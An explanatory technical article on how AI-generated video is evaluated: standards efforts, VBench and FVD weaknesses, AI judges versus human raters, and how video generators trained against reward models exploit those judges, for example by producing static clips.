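### Standards work on generated video in 2026

VQEG now has a group on generated content, described in *Subjective and objective assessment of GenAI content (SOGAI)*, that aims to standardize both human tests and automated measures. The group wants raters to judge more than a video's quality. Depending on the task, they might also assess how well the clip follows its prompt, whether it is plausible, or whether a dubbed speaker's lips match the words. The group expects difficulties because users want different things and may disagree about whether a clip has followed its prompt.

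The work is at an early stage. Gutiérrez and Brunnström report that the group's two presentations at VQEG's December 2025 meeting were both about codecs that use neural networks. One found that existing metrics are about as reliable for these codecs as for traditional ones. This is useful, but a neural codec still has an original to reproduce. VQEG members discussed the group's work again in Krakow in May 2026, according to IENT's *Video Quality Experts Group (VQEG) Meeting in Krakow, Poland* (2026). VQEG will next meet on 14 to 18 December.

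ITU's *Objective quality assessment of AI-enhanced video content* (2025) describes P.OQAI, a standard the ITU is drafting for compressed video that a neural network has enlarged or given a higher frame rate. Participants plan to collect human ratings of the flaws that such networks introduce and to build models from those ratings. The standard may help to judge a generator's final upscaling step, but it doesn't cover video made from a prompt, so its title could mislead developers of video generators. The editors produced a base text in June 2026, and the ITU's target date for the standard is December 2026.

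The closest match in the ITU's work is *Study on Subjective Quality Assessment Methods for AI-Generated Video*, which China submitted on 4 September 2026 to Working Party 6C, the ITU group for program production and quality assessment. The group met from 28 September to 1 October. Only ITU members can read the paper, but its title concerns only human tests. China submitted it as an information document, so it is a contribution to the discussion and not yet a draft standard. A trial of automated judges needs human scores to compare them with, so a standard way of collecting those scores would have to come first.

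## Where automated scores and viewers have disagreed

When an automated judge and a panel of viewers rank generators differently, the judge may be wrong, it may be measuring something the panel wasn't asked about, or the panel's ranking may be unreliable. Each problem needs a different remedy, so a developer should find the cause before changing the judge. VBench is a good place to start because its arithmetic is easy to follow.

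### How VBench calculates a total

VBench dates from 2023 and is still in routine use. *NOVA* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare ways of speeding up video generators. VBench measures each of its 16 dimensions separately, and *CAVC* (2026) and *T2V-Turbo* (2024) describe many of the tools it uses. The last column of the table shows each dimension's weight in the total.

| Dimension | What the program measures | Weight in the total |
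|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | How similar the subject looks to a vision network from frame to frame | 12.3% |
| Background consistency | The same for the background, with a different network | 12.3% |
| Temporal flickering | The average pixel difference between frames | 12.3% |
| Motion smoothness | How well a program that fills in missing frames predicts the real ones | 12.3% |
| Aesthetic quality | The predicted attractiveness of single frames | 12.3% |
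| Imaging quality | The predicted technical quality of single frames | 12.3% |
| Dynamic degree | The share of clips with more than a set amount of motion | 6.2% |
| Nine semantic dimensions, such as color, multiple objects and human action | Whether the clip shows what the prompt asked for | 2.2% each |

The calculation has four steps:

1. VBench rescales each dimension so that a fixed low value becomes 0 and a fixed high value becomes 1. For motion smoothness these values are 0.706 and 0.9975.
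2. It averages the first seven dimensions to get a quality score, giving dynamic degree half weight.
3. It averages the other nine to get a semantic score.
4. It combines the two scores: total = (4 × quality + semantic) / 5.

Suppose generator A scores 85 for quality and 70 for semantics, while generator B scores 82 and 80. Quality makes up 80% of the total, so A's total is (4 × 85 + 70) / 5, or 82.0, and B's is 81.6. A ranks higher although B follows prompts far better. B would rank higher if quality were weighted below about 77%.

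The rescaling also lets an improvement few viewers would notice raise the total as much as one most would notice. If a generator's raw smoothness rises from 98% to 99%, its total rises by about 0.42 points. To gain as much from prompts that ask for several objects, it would have to succeed on another 19% of them.

*VBench* did compare its scores with human choices, but only one dimension at a time, and its successor, *VBench-2.0* (2025), does the same. For each dimension, *VBench-2.0* compares how often human raters preferred each generator with how often that generator won on the automated score. This can show that the flicker score ranks generators as people rank them for flicker, but not that viewers care about quality four times as much as about how well the video follows the prompt.

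### Clips in which little moves

Imagine a clip that shows one good photograph for five seconds. The subject and background never change, and a program can predict every missing frame perfectly. *Free4D* (2025) gives this as the reason for also reporting dynamic degree: a static video can score well on consistency. In VBench's total, however, the two consistency measures and smoothness together have a weight of 37%, against 6% for dynamic degree. (Flicker is a separate matter, because VBench deliberately measures it on static scenes.)

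In *Knowledge-Intensive Video Generation*, Wang and Chen (2026) used nine generators to make one-minute videos that explain or demonstrate something, and scored them on six dimensions of VBench-Long, a version of VBench for longer videos. LongLive 1.0 and LongCat-Video produced the least motion, with dynamic degree scores of 57.4 and 68.2, while the other seven scored between 78.5 and 87.0. These two also ranked highest for subject consistency, background consistency and aesthetic quality. Wang and Chen conclude that LongLive's nearly static videos inflated its scores for smoothness and consistency.

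Across the nine generators in their table, dynamic degree has a Pearson correlation of about −0.90 with subject consistency, −0.75 with background consistency and −0.63 with smoothness. The two generators with the least motion account for part of this, but without them the correlation with subject consistency is still about −0.66.

Some of the pattern may reflect real mistakes, since a face is harder to keep intact when the head turns and generators that attempt more motion may get it wrong more often. Scoring camera footage of a dancer and of someone sitting still would help separate these mistakes from the score's penalty for motion. Both people keep their identity throughout, so any gap between their consistency scores is a penalty for moving.

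The weight on motion can change a ranking by itself. Wang and Chen weighted the six dimensions equally, which put LongCat-Video seventh of nine. Halving only the weight on dynamic degree, as VBench's leaderboard does, moves the model to second. Such small changes can reorder the models because all nine averages lie within about three points of each other.

### Fréchet Video Distance

An older measure has a similar weakness with motion. Google researchers introduced Fréchet Video Distance in 2018, adapting a measure for still images. The network that turns each clip into numbers originally learned to recognize human actions. If it produced only one number per clip, the distance between the generated set and the real one would be

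(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the two sets and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. The full version does the same for hundreds of numbers at once and takes account of how they vary together.

Suppose the real and generated clips both average 5, but the standard deviation is 2 for the real clips and 0.5 for the generated ones. The distance is 2.25 because the generated clips are too alike. Raters who grade one clip at a time could easily miss this, since each clip may be excellent.

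Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) may reflect what a clip shows much more than how things move, because the network it relies on can often recognize an action such as swimming from the pool in a single frame. In 2024, Ge and colleagues tested this by distorting the motion in clips while keeping the quality of individual frames about the same, and FVD rose only slightly. They could also lower FVD by selecting certain clips from a large generated set, without any improvement in motion.

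Ge and colleagues found less bias when they kept the formula but took the numbers from a network trained on large amounts of unlabeled video. JEDi, another measure from 2024, also uses such a network and drops the assumption that the numbers follow a bell curve. Neither change tests whether clips match their prompts, because the distance between two sets of clips doesn't depend on what the user asked for. A generator that ignored every prompt could score well as long as its output looked like the real set. Researchers comparing text-to-video generators have therefore turned to multi-part benchmarks and human votes.

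### Judging physical plausibility

VBench has no dimension for physics. *WorldModelBench* (2025), which does test it, compared its own results for eight generators with VBench's. For each pair of generators, it calculated how often one beat the other on each benchmark. VBench's win rates had a correlation of 0.69 with WorldModelBench's for frame quality, but only 0.28 with those for physics. A high VBench score is therefore weak evidence that a generated ball will bounce properly, though a comparison between two benchmarks doesn't show which is closer to viewers' judgments.

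VBench-2.0 added physics to its tests and has a vision-language model answer yes-or-no questions about each clip. Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026) argue in *WorldJen*, a competing benchmark, that such a judge tends to answer yes unless the failure is catastrophic. Their own judge answers ten questions per dimension on a scale from 1 to 5, so its scores can reflect smaller faults.

A judge's verdicts also depend on what it is told about the clip. *PhyDetEx* (2025) tested vision-language models on possible and impossible events in three ways: without mentioning that the clip was generated, saying that it might be, and saying that it was. With each step, the models caught more of the impossible events but also wrongly faulted more of the possible ones. *PhyDetEx* concludes that the models understand physical laws but overlook violations when they take a clip for real footage.

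A simpler reading is that the models became stricter. Suppose a judge catches 40% of impossible events and wrongly faults 10% of possible ones, and a new prompt raises these figures to 70% and 40%. Its average accuracy across the two groups stays at 65%. The judge now calls more events impossible but is no better at telling the two groups apart. If a paper reported results only for the impossible clips, this change would look like a large improvement.

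A judge can also answer correctly without watching the video. If the answer options mention a cup passing through a table, the judge can guess from the wording that something is wrong. *TRAVL* (2025) introduced a test with paired plausible and implausible videos to remove such clues, and people wrote and checked all the answer options. Developers can run an easier check on their own tests by giving the judge the questions without the video. Its accuracy should then fall to chance.

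*PhyMetric* (2026) gives its judge a written account of the physics to expect in the scene. If the same model writes the account and judges the video, its mistakes in the account may carry over to its judgment. To address this risk, *PhyMetric* tests three judges with accounts from four separate language models, and also with no account. The 50 human raters answered from the video alone, so the accounts could not influence them.

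### A benchmark asked about facts

Wang and Chen mainly asked whether a video gives correct information. For the human test, they made 108 pairs of videos, using the same prompt for both videos in a pair. Raters chose the video with fewer or less severe factual errors and, separately, the more helpful one, and could not declare a tie. The table shows how often each automated measure picked the same video as the raters for factual accuracy. The intervals are approximate and treat the pairs as independent.

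| Measure | Agreement with raters | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging quality | 38.9% | 30% to 48% |
| Motion smoothness | 39.8% | 31% to 49% |
| Average of six VBench-Long dimensions | 48.1% | 39% to 58% |
| Dynamic degree, the best single dimension | 56.5% | 47% to 66% |
| Wang and Chen's factual precision | 70.8% | 62% to 79% |

Random guessing would agree half the time, so even the best VBench-Long dimension may be no better than chance. VBench-Long was not designed to check facts, and it can correctly give a sharp, steady video of the wrong procedure a high score for imaging quality. Such a score does not measure the quality of the whole video.

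The two lowest figures look worse than chance. With seven measures in the comparison, that could be luck, so it doesn't establish that sharper and smoother videos were less accurate. The choice of pairs may also have contributed, since half came from three generators that specialize in long videos. Among these, Helios-Base had by far the lowest imaging quality and the highest factual precision, and LongLive had the reverse. This contrast alone could have lowered the figure for imaging quality considerably.

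Wang and Chen's own measure has a language model list a video's factual claims and check each one. Factual precision is the share that are correct. The measure clearly does better than chance, but it misses some errors. One video about a blood pressure monitor showed the wrong display and buttons, but it scored 100% because the list of claims described only a generic monitor and cuff. The model that checked the claims, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also planned the videos, so if it is wrong about a product, it can write the error into the plan and later mark it correct.

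Only one person judged each pair, so the study can't show how often a second person would have agreed, or how close 70.8% is to the best possible figure.

### What viewers miss

Wang and Chen gave their raters a reference video and encouraged them to search online, because most people can't check facts just by watching. One of their examples shows how to set up cellular service on a Google Pixel 10. In the wrong version, someone inserts a SIM card, but the phone has no card slot and the setup is done in software. A viewer who doesn't know the phone could easily prefer the wrong version and then be unable to follow it. For medical, technical or scientific videos, the standard should come from documents or specialists.

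Both viewers' and experts' judgments of physical errors can matter. *Physion-Eval* (2026) therefore uses sixteen untrained viewers to test whether people notice an error, and experts to record when it occurs and which physical principle it breaks. A filmmaker may care only about the errors that viewers notice, but someone who uses the clips to teach physics needs the experts' list.

Viewers also have difficulty judging whether a video follows professional instructions. For example, a viewer who hasn't read the script can't know whether it asked for a J-cut, in which the sound of the next shot begins before the picture changes. Zeng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coherence*, tested 13 generators on such instructions and found that attractive videos were only slightly more likely to carry them out. A judge that predicts general appeal would therefore be a poor way for a film editor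 to check whether a video followed instructions.

### Benchmarks and public votes

Public voting sites show a user two videos from unnamed generators and ask which is better. As *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) explains, such sites usually turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. This model gives each generator a strength p, so that

probability that A beats B = p_A / (p_A + p_B).

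The sites then convert strengths to a scale on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a lead of 39 points means the leader wins about 56% of the time.

*Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance's report on its own generator, gives the generator's Arena.AI ratings on 8 April 2026. It ranked first in both text-to-video (1450 ± 15) and image-to-video (1449 ± 11). ByteDance presents these rankings as support for its own benchmark results. But one generator ranking first on both Arena.AI and the benchmark is almost no evidence that they agree on the other generators. A proper comparison would use the same version of every generator that appears on both and report the correlation with its confidence interval.

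Several studies have compared automated scores with the judgments of recruited raters. Inbasekar and colleagues collected 2,696 votes from seven people on six generators, and their judge ranked all six in the same order as the votes. A random order would match exactly one time in 720. However, the human ratings formed three groups with clear gaps between them, and the researchers claim only that the judge reproduces those groups.

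*VibeVideoBench* (2026) tested nine AI systems that make videos by writing code. Sometimes a system delivers no video. When the judge scored only the delivered videos, its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the human one. When a missing video counted as zero, the correlation fell to 0.77. One system, Argon, dropped from fourth place to seventh, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from ninth to sixth.

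The judge was no less accurate than before. It disagreed with viewers because they compared pairs of finished videos, while its score also counted failed requests as zeros to measure what a customer can expect from a request. Viewers' votes measure only whose finished videos are best. If one system delivers 95% of its videos at an average score of 70, and another delivers 70% at an average of 80, the second makes better videos, but the first averages more per request, 66.5 to 56. Public voting sites would have the same gap if they showed only finished videos.

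People and automated judges also differ in how readily they declare a tie. *WorldReasonBench* estimated this tendency for both, and the figure for human experts was about twice that for its judge (0.148 against 0.070). The judge can therefore rate one generator clearly above another that people consider its equal, even when its overall ranking agrees well with theirs.

### Checklists and tools

Automated scores can also agree closely with people, as the fixed rules in *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* did on puzzles with a correct answer. *MSAVBench* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a much less clear-cut task, judging videos with several shots and sound. Thirty specialists made 1,200 comparisons between videos from 16 systems, and the ranking from their votes had a Spearman correlation of 0.915 with the benchmark's ranking. With only 16 systems, the approximate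 interval runs from 0.77 to 0.97.

The total score is the average of 11 dimensions multiplied by the share of requested shots that the system delivered. Missing shots therefore lower the total proportionally. Raters could notice missing shots too, because they saw the prompt beside each pair of videos.

Wei and colleagues also examined three items that are hard for vision-language models. They had the model answer a checklist of questions about the story, such as whether events occur in the right order, instead of asking it for a score. For layout, the model could use other programs to locate objects and body poses before it answered. The table gives Spearman correlations with specialists' votes.

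| Item | Larger model, direct score | Smaller model, checklist or tools | Larger model, checklist or tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of the story | 0.600 | 0.820 | 0.850 |
| Layout from shot to shot | 0.429 | 0.732 | 0.767 |
| Layout within a shot | 0.405 | 0.741 | 0.786 |

Each of these correlations covers only ten methods, so the confidence intervals are wide (about 0.47 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.850). The smaller model with help beat the larger one without it on all three items, which is more convincing than any single correlation. A model that has to find the left hand before saying whether that hand holds the cup has less opportunity to guess.

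The result still has limits. The raters were professional researchers and annotators, and the team that designed the measures also ran the human test. The systems' totals range from 54 to 76, so much of the ranking is easy. Four of the systems lie between 71.9 and 72.6, and a high correlation over all 16 systems gives little reason to trust the order of those four.

### Finding the cause

These cases have five main causes, and each leaves a different sign.

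| Cause | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| A different question | Imaging quality used as a check on facts | The judge agrees with people once they answer the same question |
| Missing information | A list of claims that leaves out what the device looks like | Raters who receive only what the judge receives agree with it |
| Poor weighting | LongCat-Video's move from seventh to second | Separate dimensions agree with people but the total does not |
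| Unfamiliar content | A judge that takes generated clips for real footage | Agreement falls for one type of clip, although raters still agree with each other |
| Noisy human data | A swap between two systems that raters can't separate | Disagreements cluster where raters split, and shrink with more votes |

When a judge and viewers disagree, checking the human data first is sensible because it requires no new work on the judge. In *VibeVideoBench*, the human and judge rankings of delivered videos differed only in the order of the last two systems, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. People put them just 18 points apart, so the higher-rated one would win about 53% of the time, which is too small an advantage to justify retraining a judge.

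For votes on pairs, the agreement between raters limits the agreement that any judge can expect. If two raters agree on a share a of the pairs, a judge that always made the more popular choice would match a single vote in at least a share a of cases and at most

(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

Raters in Inbasekar and colleagues' study agreed 66.9% of the time on average, so the best possible judge would match a single vote between 67% and 79% of the time. The figure would be 67% if raters were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 79% if all pairs were equally hard. If Wang and Chen's raters were about as consistent, factual precision's 70.8% would be close to the maximum. Random votes pull agreement towards 50%, so a judge that stays well below 50% over many pairs must have some other problem.

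To check whether the judge is missing information, the developer can show some raters exactly what it receives. Besides skipping frames, the judge's software often shrinks them. Inbasekar and colleagues point out that VBench's consistency measures work on frames of 224 by 224 pixels. A hand 100 pixels wide in a 1080p frame would then be between 12 and 21 pixels wide, depending on whether the software crops the frame. Raters who saw the hand at that size probably couldn't count its fingers either.

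Developers can easily test for poor weighting by recalculating the total with other reasonable weights. If the generators' ranking changes, they should publish the separate scores and let users choose. They could also learn the weights from human votes. Inbasekar and colleagues did this with 30 prompts and kept 20 others for validation, but both sets used the same six generators, so the weights may not work for other generators.

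Unfamiliar content is the hardest cause to identify, because a low score may be correct. Wei and colleagues compared ten systems on this point, and all scored lower on prompts with unrealistic subjects or scenes, by 2.0 points for HappyHorse and 4.6 for JavisDiT++. The researchers attribute the drop to the generators, which is plausible, but a judge trained on few examples of something like a smiling slice of toast might also mark down a good one. Separate human ratings for realistic and unrealistic clips would settle the question. If people's ratings fall by as much as the judge's, the generators are the cause.

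## When a judge becomes the training target

The checks so far assume that the clips stay the same, but training a generator on a judge's scores changes the clips it makes. A judge can pass every earlier check and still be a poor training target, because it may make its worst errors on clips that no generator was making when the panel gave its ratings.

### How developers build a reward model

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a reward model called VideoReward in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*. To build it, they gave 16,000 prompts to 12 generators and arranged the resulting 108,000 clips into 182,000 pairs, each containing clips from the same prompt but different generators. Professional annotators chose the better clip or declared a tie, separately for picture quality, motion and match to the prompt.

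The annotators also graded each clip from 1 to 5, so Liu and colleagues could compare grades with choices as training data. Judges trained on choices were more accurate at every training set size, probably because people can often see a small difference between two clips even when they would give both a 4.

A reward model gives each clip a score r, and a formula turns two clips' scores into the probabilities of the three possible answers. VideoReward uses a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. If p = e^r, then

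probability that people prefer A = p_A / (p_A + 5 × p_B)

probability that people prefer B = p_B / (p_B + 5 × p_A),

and the rest is the probability of a tie. The 5 sets how common ties are. Replacing it with 1 gives the ordinary model, which has none.

| A's lead in score | People prefer A | Tie | People prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| 2 | 60% | 38% | 3% |
| 4 | 92% | 8% | 0.4% |

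Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' answers as probable as possible. Trained without ties, the network often gave clearly different scores to clips that people considered equal. This would be a nuisance in a benchmark, but it is worse in a training target, because the difference in scores will affect what the generator learns.

VideoReward's network processes the video before the prompt. It produces the picture and motion scores between these two steps, so the prompt can't affect them, and produces the prompt-match score after both. Hiding the prompt from raters serves the same purpose.

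On 26,500 new video pairs from recent generators, VideoReward agreed with annotators on 76% of pairs for picture quality, 75% for motion and 72% for prompt match, excluding ties. An older judge, VideoScore, agreed with people on 72% of pairs from early generators but only 50% of the recent ones, which is no better than chance, so its earlier validation no longer held.

VideoReward was trained on pairs of clips from different generators, but a judge used to train a generator has to tell apart clips that all come from that generator.

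### Three ways to steer a generator

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-several selection, which leaves the generator unchanged. The generator makes several clips for a prompt, the judge scores them, and the user keeps the highest-scoring one.

In preference training, the developer starts with pairs of clips in which people or a judge have picked a winner. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares the generator with a frozen copy of itself. Let w be the logarithm of how many times likelier the generator is than the frozen copy to produce the winner, and l the same for the loser. Training reduces

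−log( 1 / (1 + e^(−β(w − l))) ),

which means making winners likelier and losers less likely. Here β controls how strongly the frozen copy holds the generator back. The probability of a whole clip is hard to calculate for most video generators, so developers use a substitute based on how well the generator removes noise from that clip.

In reinforcement learning, the generator makes new clips throughout training and the judge scores them. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), takes several clips from one prompt and gives each an advantage,

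(clip's score − group's average) / group's standard deviation.

If four clips score 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 4.7, their advantages are about −0.7, −0.6, −0.4 and +1.7. Training then makes the steps that produced the last clip much more likely, whether the clip is better or the judge made a mistake.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original generator. Training then aims for the highest value of

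average score − β × distance from the original generator,

where the distance is a measure called KL divergence. A large β keeps the generator close to its starting point.

### What the score gains and what viewers gain

Suppose a developer uses judge J to choose among outputs for one prompt. The outputs' true quality has a variance of 0.10, and J's errors have a variance of 0.15. J's scores have a variance of 0.25, or a standard deviation of 0.5. If everything follows a bell curve, the highest score among eight clips will on average be 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so selection raises the score by an average of 1.42 × 0.5, or 0.71.

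Quality accounts for 0.10/0.25, or 40%, of the variance in J's scores. Quality therefore rises by only 0.28, and the other 0.43 of the score gain is error that happened to favor the chosen clip. A perfect judge would have raised quality by 0.45. Using J is still worthwhile, but a developer who relies on the score will think the clips have improved two and a half times as much as they have.

Training can raise scores much further than selection can. With the penalty above, the ideal result multiplies each clip's original probability by e^(score/β) and then rescales the total to 1. In this example, the average score rises by 0.25/β and quality by 0.10/β. The predicted gains are 0.5 and 0.2 when β is 0.5, and 2.5 and 1.0 when β is 0.1. But a score 2.5 above the original average is five standard deviations out, and fewer than one in three million of the original clips would reach it. The predicted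 gain in quality assumes that J's errors follow the same pattern at such high scores, and an ordinary validation set has no clips that could test this.

A rare fault shows how badly that assumption can fail. Suppose one clip in 10,000 has a frozen background, and J scores such clips two grades too high. A validation set of 400 clips has only a 4% chance of containing one. Selecting the best of eight will seldom encounter the fault either. In training, however, the extra two grades multiply the probability of these clips by e^(2/β) compared with other clips:

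| β | Share of clips with a frozen background after training |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 69% |
| 0.1 | Nearly 100% |

Real training rarely reaches this ideal result, but it moves in the same direction.

### Raising VMAF without improving the picture

Streaming engineers have already made a tuning target of VMAF, a full-reference judge that Netflix developed with the University of Southern California. VMAF combines several simple measurements of a video using a formula fitted to viewers' mean opinion scores. Because it agreed well with viewers, engineers began to use it to compare codecs, and then to tune them. One team found that tuning a codec's own decisions for VMAF reduced the data needed for a given VMAF score by 4.7%, while altering the video before compression reduced it by 37.9%.

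In 2019, researchers showed that adjusting contrast and sharpening edges could raise VMAF scores by 5% to 6%, but they did not examine how the results looked. Netflix responded with VMAF NEG ("no enhancement gain"), which is meant to exclude gains from such processing. The company recommended NEG for comparing codecs and the original VMAF for judging compression and enhancement together.

In *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021) tested both versions by applying contrast changes, sharpening and other simple filters to 618 videos. They used a search program to find the settings that raised the score most. The most effective filter, which adjusts contrast separately in each part of the picture, raised VMAF by a median of 50%, and by as much as 218.8%, above the score of an untouched copy of the original.

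Siniukov and colleagues then had 114 people compare versions of six videos. People chose the original over an altered version 58% of the time, although the alterations had raised VMAF by an average of 46%. Most of the filters left the picture looking the same or worse, but viewers gave high ratings to one that compresses the range of brightness. This may have been a matter of taste, since a more vivid picture can be more attractive even if it is less faithful to the original.

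VMAF NEG was harder to manipulate than VMAF, but sharpening combined with brightness adjustment still raised its score by 5.9% on average and by up to 23.6%. Siniukov and colleagues concluded that neither metric should be the only measure in a comparison without human ratings.

Their search adjusted only a few settings per filter. Training a generator adjusts millions or billions of weights, so it can raise a score in many more ways. A judge of text-to-video also has no original video to compare with the output.

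### What generators have learned to exploit

Liu and colleagues trained a generator by DPO on the average of VideoReward's three scores. They tried both a constant penalty and one that is weaker at the noisier stages of generation. The table shows how often VideoReward scored the trained generator's clip above the original generator's, and the total score from VBench, a separate benchmark.

| | Picture | Motion | Prompt match | VBench total |
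|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 50% | 50% | 50% | 83.2 |
| Varying penalty | 88% | 91% | 28% | 80.9 |
| Constant penalty | 91% | 81% | 68% | 83.4 |

With the varying penalty, the generator learned to make attractive, smooth clips that followed the prompt less well. Prompt match was a third of the target, but gains in the other two scores could outweigh a loss there. The constant penalty fixed this. Liu and colleagues checked that version by having two people compare each pair of clips, with a third settling disagreements. They report that the votes confirmed the improvement. The human votes matter because VideoReward had also labeled the training pairs, so its own win rates are weak evidence.

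In another experiment, Liu and colleagues used a related judge to steer each clip during generation. When they gave all the weight to picture and motion quality, the win rate for prompt match fell to 27%. Qualities left out of the target can get worse without lowering the score. They also acknowledge that too much DPO training damaged the generator, and that VideoReward can keep giving high scores after people see a marked drop in quality.

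Loss of movement is another common failure. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies it in a small version of the open generator Wan2.1. Like most video generators, Wan2.1 removes noise step by step from a compressed form of video, called a latent, and then converts the result to pixels. A latent reward model scores the latent directly, which saves time and memory.

When Su and colleagues trained the generator against a fixed latent reward model, with nothing to hold it back, the clips began to blur after about 15 updates and collapsed within 100. Continuing to train on real video at the same time slowed the damage:

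| Updates | Judge's score | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2 | 67.1 | 97.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 97.6 |

The last three columns are VBench scores. The generator raised its reward by making clips with less movement, and subject consistency rose because still clips are easy to keep consistent. A different table in *CORE* lists a dynamic degree of 67.1 and an imaging quality of 60.0 for the generator trained on a fixed judge after 500 updates, so it is unclear whether motion or picture quality declines first.

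Before any training, the judge gave generated clips an average score of 0.666 and real ones 0.551, which was a warning sign because real footage was supposed to be the better material. Scoring some camera footage along with the generator's output is an easy way to find such a problem.

The survey of video generation models by Li and colleagues lists other results of imperfect rewards, including exaggerated motion, overly smooth motion and local improvements that hide failures elsewhere in the clip. Some of these problems may start with the preferences of human annotators. The survey describes research in which annotators favored slow clips because those had fewer visible flaws. To counter this, the researchers built both clips of a pair from the same real video, so that they moved alike, and collected a separate preference for each segment.

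The penalty itself may also discourage movement. Zhai and colleagues argue that KL divergence favors small, safe movements because they stay close to the original generator, so they replace it with a Wasserstein distance. One of their comparisons tested the effect of cleaning the human labels, not the new penalty, and found that cleaning raised dynamic degree by 0.7 to 1.8 points across three generators.

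### Judges with equal accuracy can train differently

Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, blame some reward hacking on how judges score good clips. A judge trained only to rank good clips above bad ones can still give a few good clips extremely high scores because of some irrelevant feature. Reinforcement learning will then steer the generator toward that feature.

Lian and colleagues' remedy starts with simpler human labels. Annotators marked each of 250,000 clips as a pass or a fail for physical plausibility, deformed subjects and match to the prompt. In a test, five annotators agreed more on these labels (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49) than on comparisons between clips (0.35). The researchers then trained the judge on pairs in which a passing clip beats a failing one and pairs in which two passing clips tie. The ties pull the passing clips' scores together, which flattens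 the peaks.

They used different versions of the judge to train Tencent's generator HunyuanVideo. The table shows the results from two programs that were not used in the training. VBench-2.0's human fidelity measure checks whether bodies, clothes and identity stay correct.

| Pairs used to train the judge | Judge's accuracy | Human fidelity of the generator | VideoReward's motion score |
|---|---|---|---|
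| None (original generator) | | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Pass beats fail | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Also ties between passes and between fails | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.069 |
| Also ties between passes only | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |

The judges' accuracies differ by less than one percentage point, yet the last judge produced the best generator on both measures. In another comparison, Lian and colleagues added a penalty that pushed the judge's scores toward two values, one for passes and one for fails. The judge's accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 78.3%, but the trained generator's motion score fell from 0.330 to 0.115. Accuracy on labeled clips therefore isn't enough to choose which judge to train on. The tables don't show how much results vary across repeated training runs, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

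Treating all passes as ties makes sense for a fault that is either present or absent, such as a third arm, but not for beauty, where two acceptable clips may differ a lot. Lian and colleagues recommend such ties only for qualities where two passing clips are practically equal.

The gain also appeared on a measure that wasn't the training target. The generator trained on SoliReward scored higher on VideoReward's motion score than a generator trained directly on that score, and the latter reached only 0.161. But Lian and colleagues checked the trained generator with other programs and example frames, not a panel of viewers. The programs may share a weakness, such as favoring cautious movement, so the result doesn't show that viewers would see an improvement.

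Su and colleagues' results suggest that accuracy helps but isn't enough. They built latent judges from four different layers of the generator's network and counted the updates before motion collapsed. All four judges eventually failed. The most accurate, at 76.4%, lasted longest, with 850 updates, but one with 71.6% accuracy lasted only 290, fewer than the 420 for the least accurate, at 68.2%.

### Anchoring the generator and refitting the judge

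Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, alternate between updates that raise the latent judge's score and updates that train the generator on real videos to keep it from drifting. They trained the judge on about 24,000 clips of people, after leaving out those with middling or mixed ratings.

On their own test prompts, dynamic degree rose from 22 to 68, whereas it collapsed in *CORE*, and a VBench-2.0 measure of human anatomy rose from 84 to 95. Thirty people made 2,250 comparisons of overall quality and favored this method over three other ways of training the generator. The comparisons did not include the original generator, so they support the choice of method but do not directly show how much the training improved quality for viewers. They also covered only 25 prompts, a limitation that repeated votes on the same clips can't fix.

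After their fixed judge failed even with training on real video, Su and colleagues began updating the judge along with the generator. Before each generator update, the judge gets ten updates on real videos and the generator's latest clips. It has to score a good real video above both a generated clip and a worse real video. The comparison with a worse real video is meant to teach the judge about quality, not only how to recognize generated footage.

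Refitting the judge did not by itself prevent reward hacking. In two runs without further safeguards, dynamic degree rose to between 84 and 90, then fell below 20. Su and colleagues therefore changed the generator's target too. The generator's reward stops increasing once its clip scores as high as a real video for the same prompt, and another term keeps the judge's internal description of the generated clip close to that of the real one.

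In the main results, this method averages 84.1 over six VBench dimensions, compared with 81.4 for the original generator. But the appendix lists two runs with the same safeguards and number of updates that averaged only 81.0 and 81.4. In those runs, more movement came with poorer imaging quality and subject consistency. The evidence that the method prevents collapse is stronger than the evidence that it improves the clips. Both come from VBench and VBench-2.0, without a human panel.

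Training on automated scores can produce gains that people see. *T2V-Turbo* used image and video judges to train a faster version of an existing generator. Human raters compared clips from 700 prompts and preferred the faster version's four-step output to the original's 50-step output.

### What a check with VBench can establish

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FIRM-Video*, use one program to check the choices of another. Their judge gives separate scores for following instructions, physical and everyday plausibility, and picture quality. Its training data came from checklists on which a larger model had to verify each item before the clip was scored. On 250 clips rated by experts, the judge's average error was 0.78 of a grade.

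To test selection, Zhang and colleagues generated eight clips for each prompt with three generators. They calculated the VBench total for clips chosen at random, by a general vision-language model (InternVL3-8B), and by their own judge.

| Generator | Random choice | InternVL3-8B | FIRM-Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaVie-Base | 79.42 | 80.45 | 80.72 |
| CogVideoX-2B | 78.57 | 78.35 | 79.68 |
| Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B | 80.40 | 81.70 | 82.36 |

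FIRM-Video's choices had the highest total for all three generators. This is better evidence than a rise in the judge's own score, which selecting by that score guarantees. The result also tests the kind of comparison that selection requires, since the judge had to choose among one generator's clips for one prompt.

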